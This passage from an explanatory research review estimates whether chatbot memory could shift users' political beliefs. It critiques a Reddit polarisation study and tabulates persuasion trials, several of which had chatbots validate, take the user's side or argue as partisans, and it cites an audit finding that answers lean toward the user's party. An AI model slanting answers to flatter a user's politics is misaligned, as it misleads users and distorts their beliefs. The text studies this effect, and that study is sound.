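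The way the researchers classified users could be a bigger problem. They labelled people liberal or conservative from comments posted between June and November 2021, which includes the comparison year's "before" period, September to November 2021. Suppose someone with mixed views happened to complain about gas prices that October. The complaint makes them more likely to be labelled conservative and also makes their "before" score more conservative, so their later, more typical comments look like a move to the centre. In the year of ChatGPT's launch, both periods came long after the labelling, so the same drift wouldn't appear. Subtracting the comparison year's change from the launch year's could then show growing polarisation even if ChatGPT had no effect.

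This error would be largest among people who rarely comment, because a single remark can decide their label. Wang and colleagues found the increase in this same group. They interpret the pattern differently, since these users' comments also showed more signs of AI writing after the launch. They ran several checks to rule out the 2022 midterm elections and wider trends on Reddit, but these checks wouldn't necessarily detect a problem with the labels.

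Even if the shift is real, the study measured what people posted, not what they believed. Someone who lets ChatGPT polish a comment may publish a stronger opinion than they hold. ChatGPT also had no memory at the time, so the study can't show what memory adds.

### What carries over to memory

The trials differ from a test of memory in how they set up the chatbot and what they compared it with. The table lists both, along with when each trial last measured beliefs or attitudes.

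| Trial | What the researchers changed | Main comparison | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Told the chatbot to validate or challenge the user | Chat about pets | After the chat |
| Cheng and colleagues | Made the model take the user's side | Model made less agreeable | After the answer or chat |
| Shu and colleagues | Varied the framing of historical accounts | Wikipedia's account | After reading |
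| Fisher and colleagues | Told the chatbot to answer as a partisan | Neutral chatbot | After the chat |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Told the chatbot to persuade, with or without personal information | No persuasive chat, or no personal information | About a month |
| Walter, first trial | Told the chatbot to move the user to the middle | Chatbot told to validate | About 29 days |
| Hruschka and Appel | Told the chatbot to argue against the user | Chat about firefighters | After the chat |

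Other trials also show that one-sided answers can move political beliefs. This holds for several models, for familiar and obscure issues, and for slants that match the user's own party. The trials also consistently link the effect to the information in the answers. Rathje and colleagues traced it to one-sided facts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that facts persuaded better than any other strategy they tried, and Walter found that people who learned something new moved most. Memory can affect which facts an answer includes, so it could change beliefs in the same way.

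The effect sizes in these trials don't carry over to memory, because memory changes a chatbot's answers much less. The Princeton audit found an average shift towards the user's party of about 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. None of the belief trials scored the chatbot's answers on that scale, so any conversion requires a guess. If the agreeable chatbot in Rathje and colleagues' first experiment leaned two points further towards the user than an ordinary one, memory's shift would be one twenty-fifth as large. If beliefs also move in proportion, memory would raise extremity by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.68 in that experiment.

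An effect that small would be almost impossible to detect. If changes in people's attitudes between the two measurements have a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial would need more than 130,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it. An effect would be easier to detect among users whose politics the chatbot knows. If a fifth of users accounted for the whole shift in the audit, their answers would move by about 0.4 points and their extremity by about 0.5. A trial restricted to such users would need about 5,500 people in each group.

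A reasonable first guess, at least for ordinary decisions, is that beliefs move in proportion to the slant. Conlon and Schwardmann found a fairly steady relationship across their tasks, in which more one-sided advice went with less convergence. However, a slight slant could have no effect, or it could have a larger effect than its size suggests because nobody notices it. The evidence for the second possibility is weak, since Fisher and colleagues' participants moved just as much when they noticed the slant.

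Repeated conversations could make a small effect larger. If 40% of a conversation's effect remains after a month, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial, and the effect fades at a steady rate, a user who had one such conversation every month would eventually show about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. A user who had one every week would show about five times the effect. For the average user in the example above, five times the effect is still only half a percentage point. For users whose politics the chatbot knows, it would be nearly 3 points, about as much as the effect of a single chat with a chatbot told to agree.

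These figures are based on the assumption that the tenth slanted answer persuades as well as the first, which is unlikely if it repeats facts the user has already read. Kalla's eight-week trial, in which covert persuasion had little effect, is another reason to expect a smaller effect. But the feedback loop described earlier could make later answers more slanted. We can't tell from trials of single conversations which tendency is stronger.
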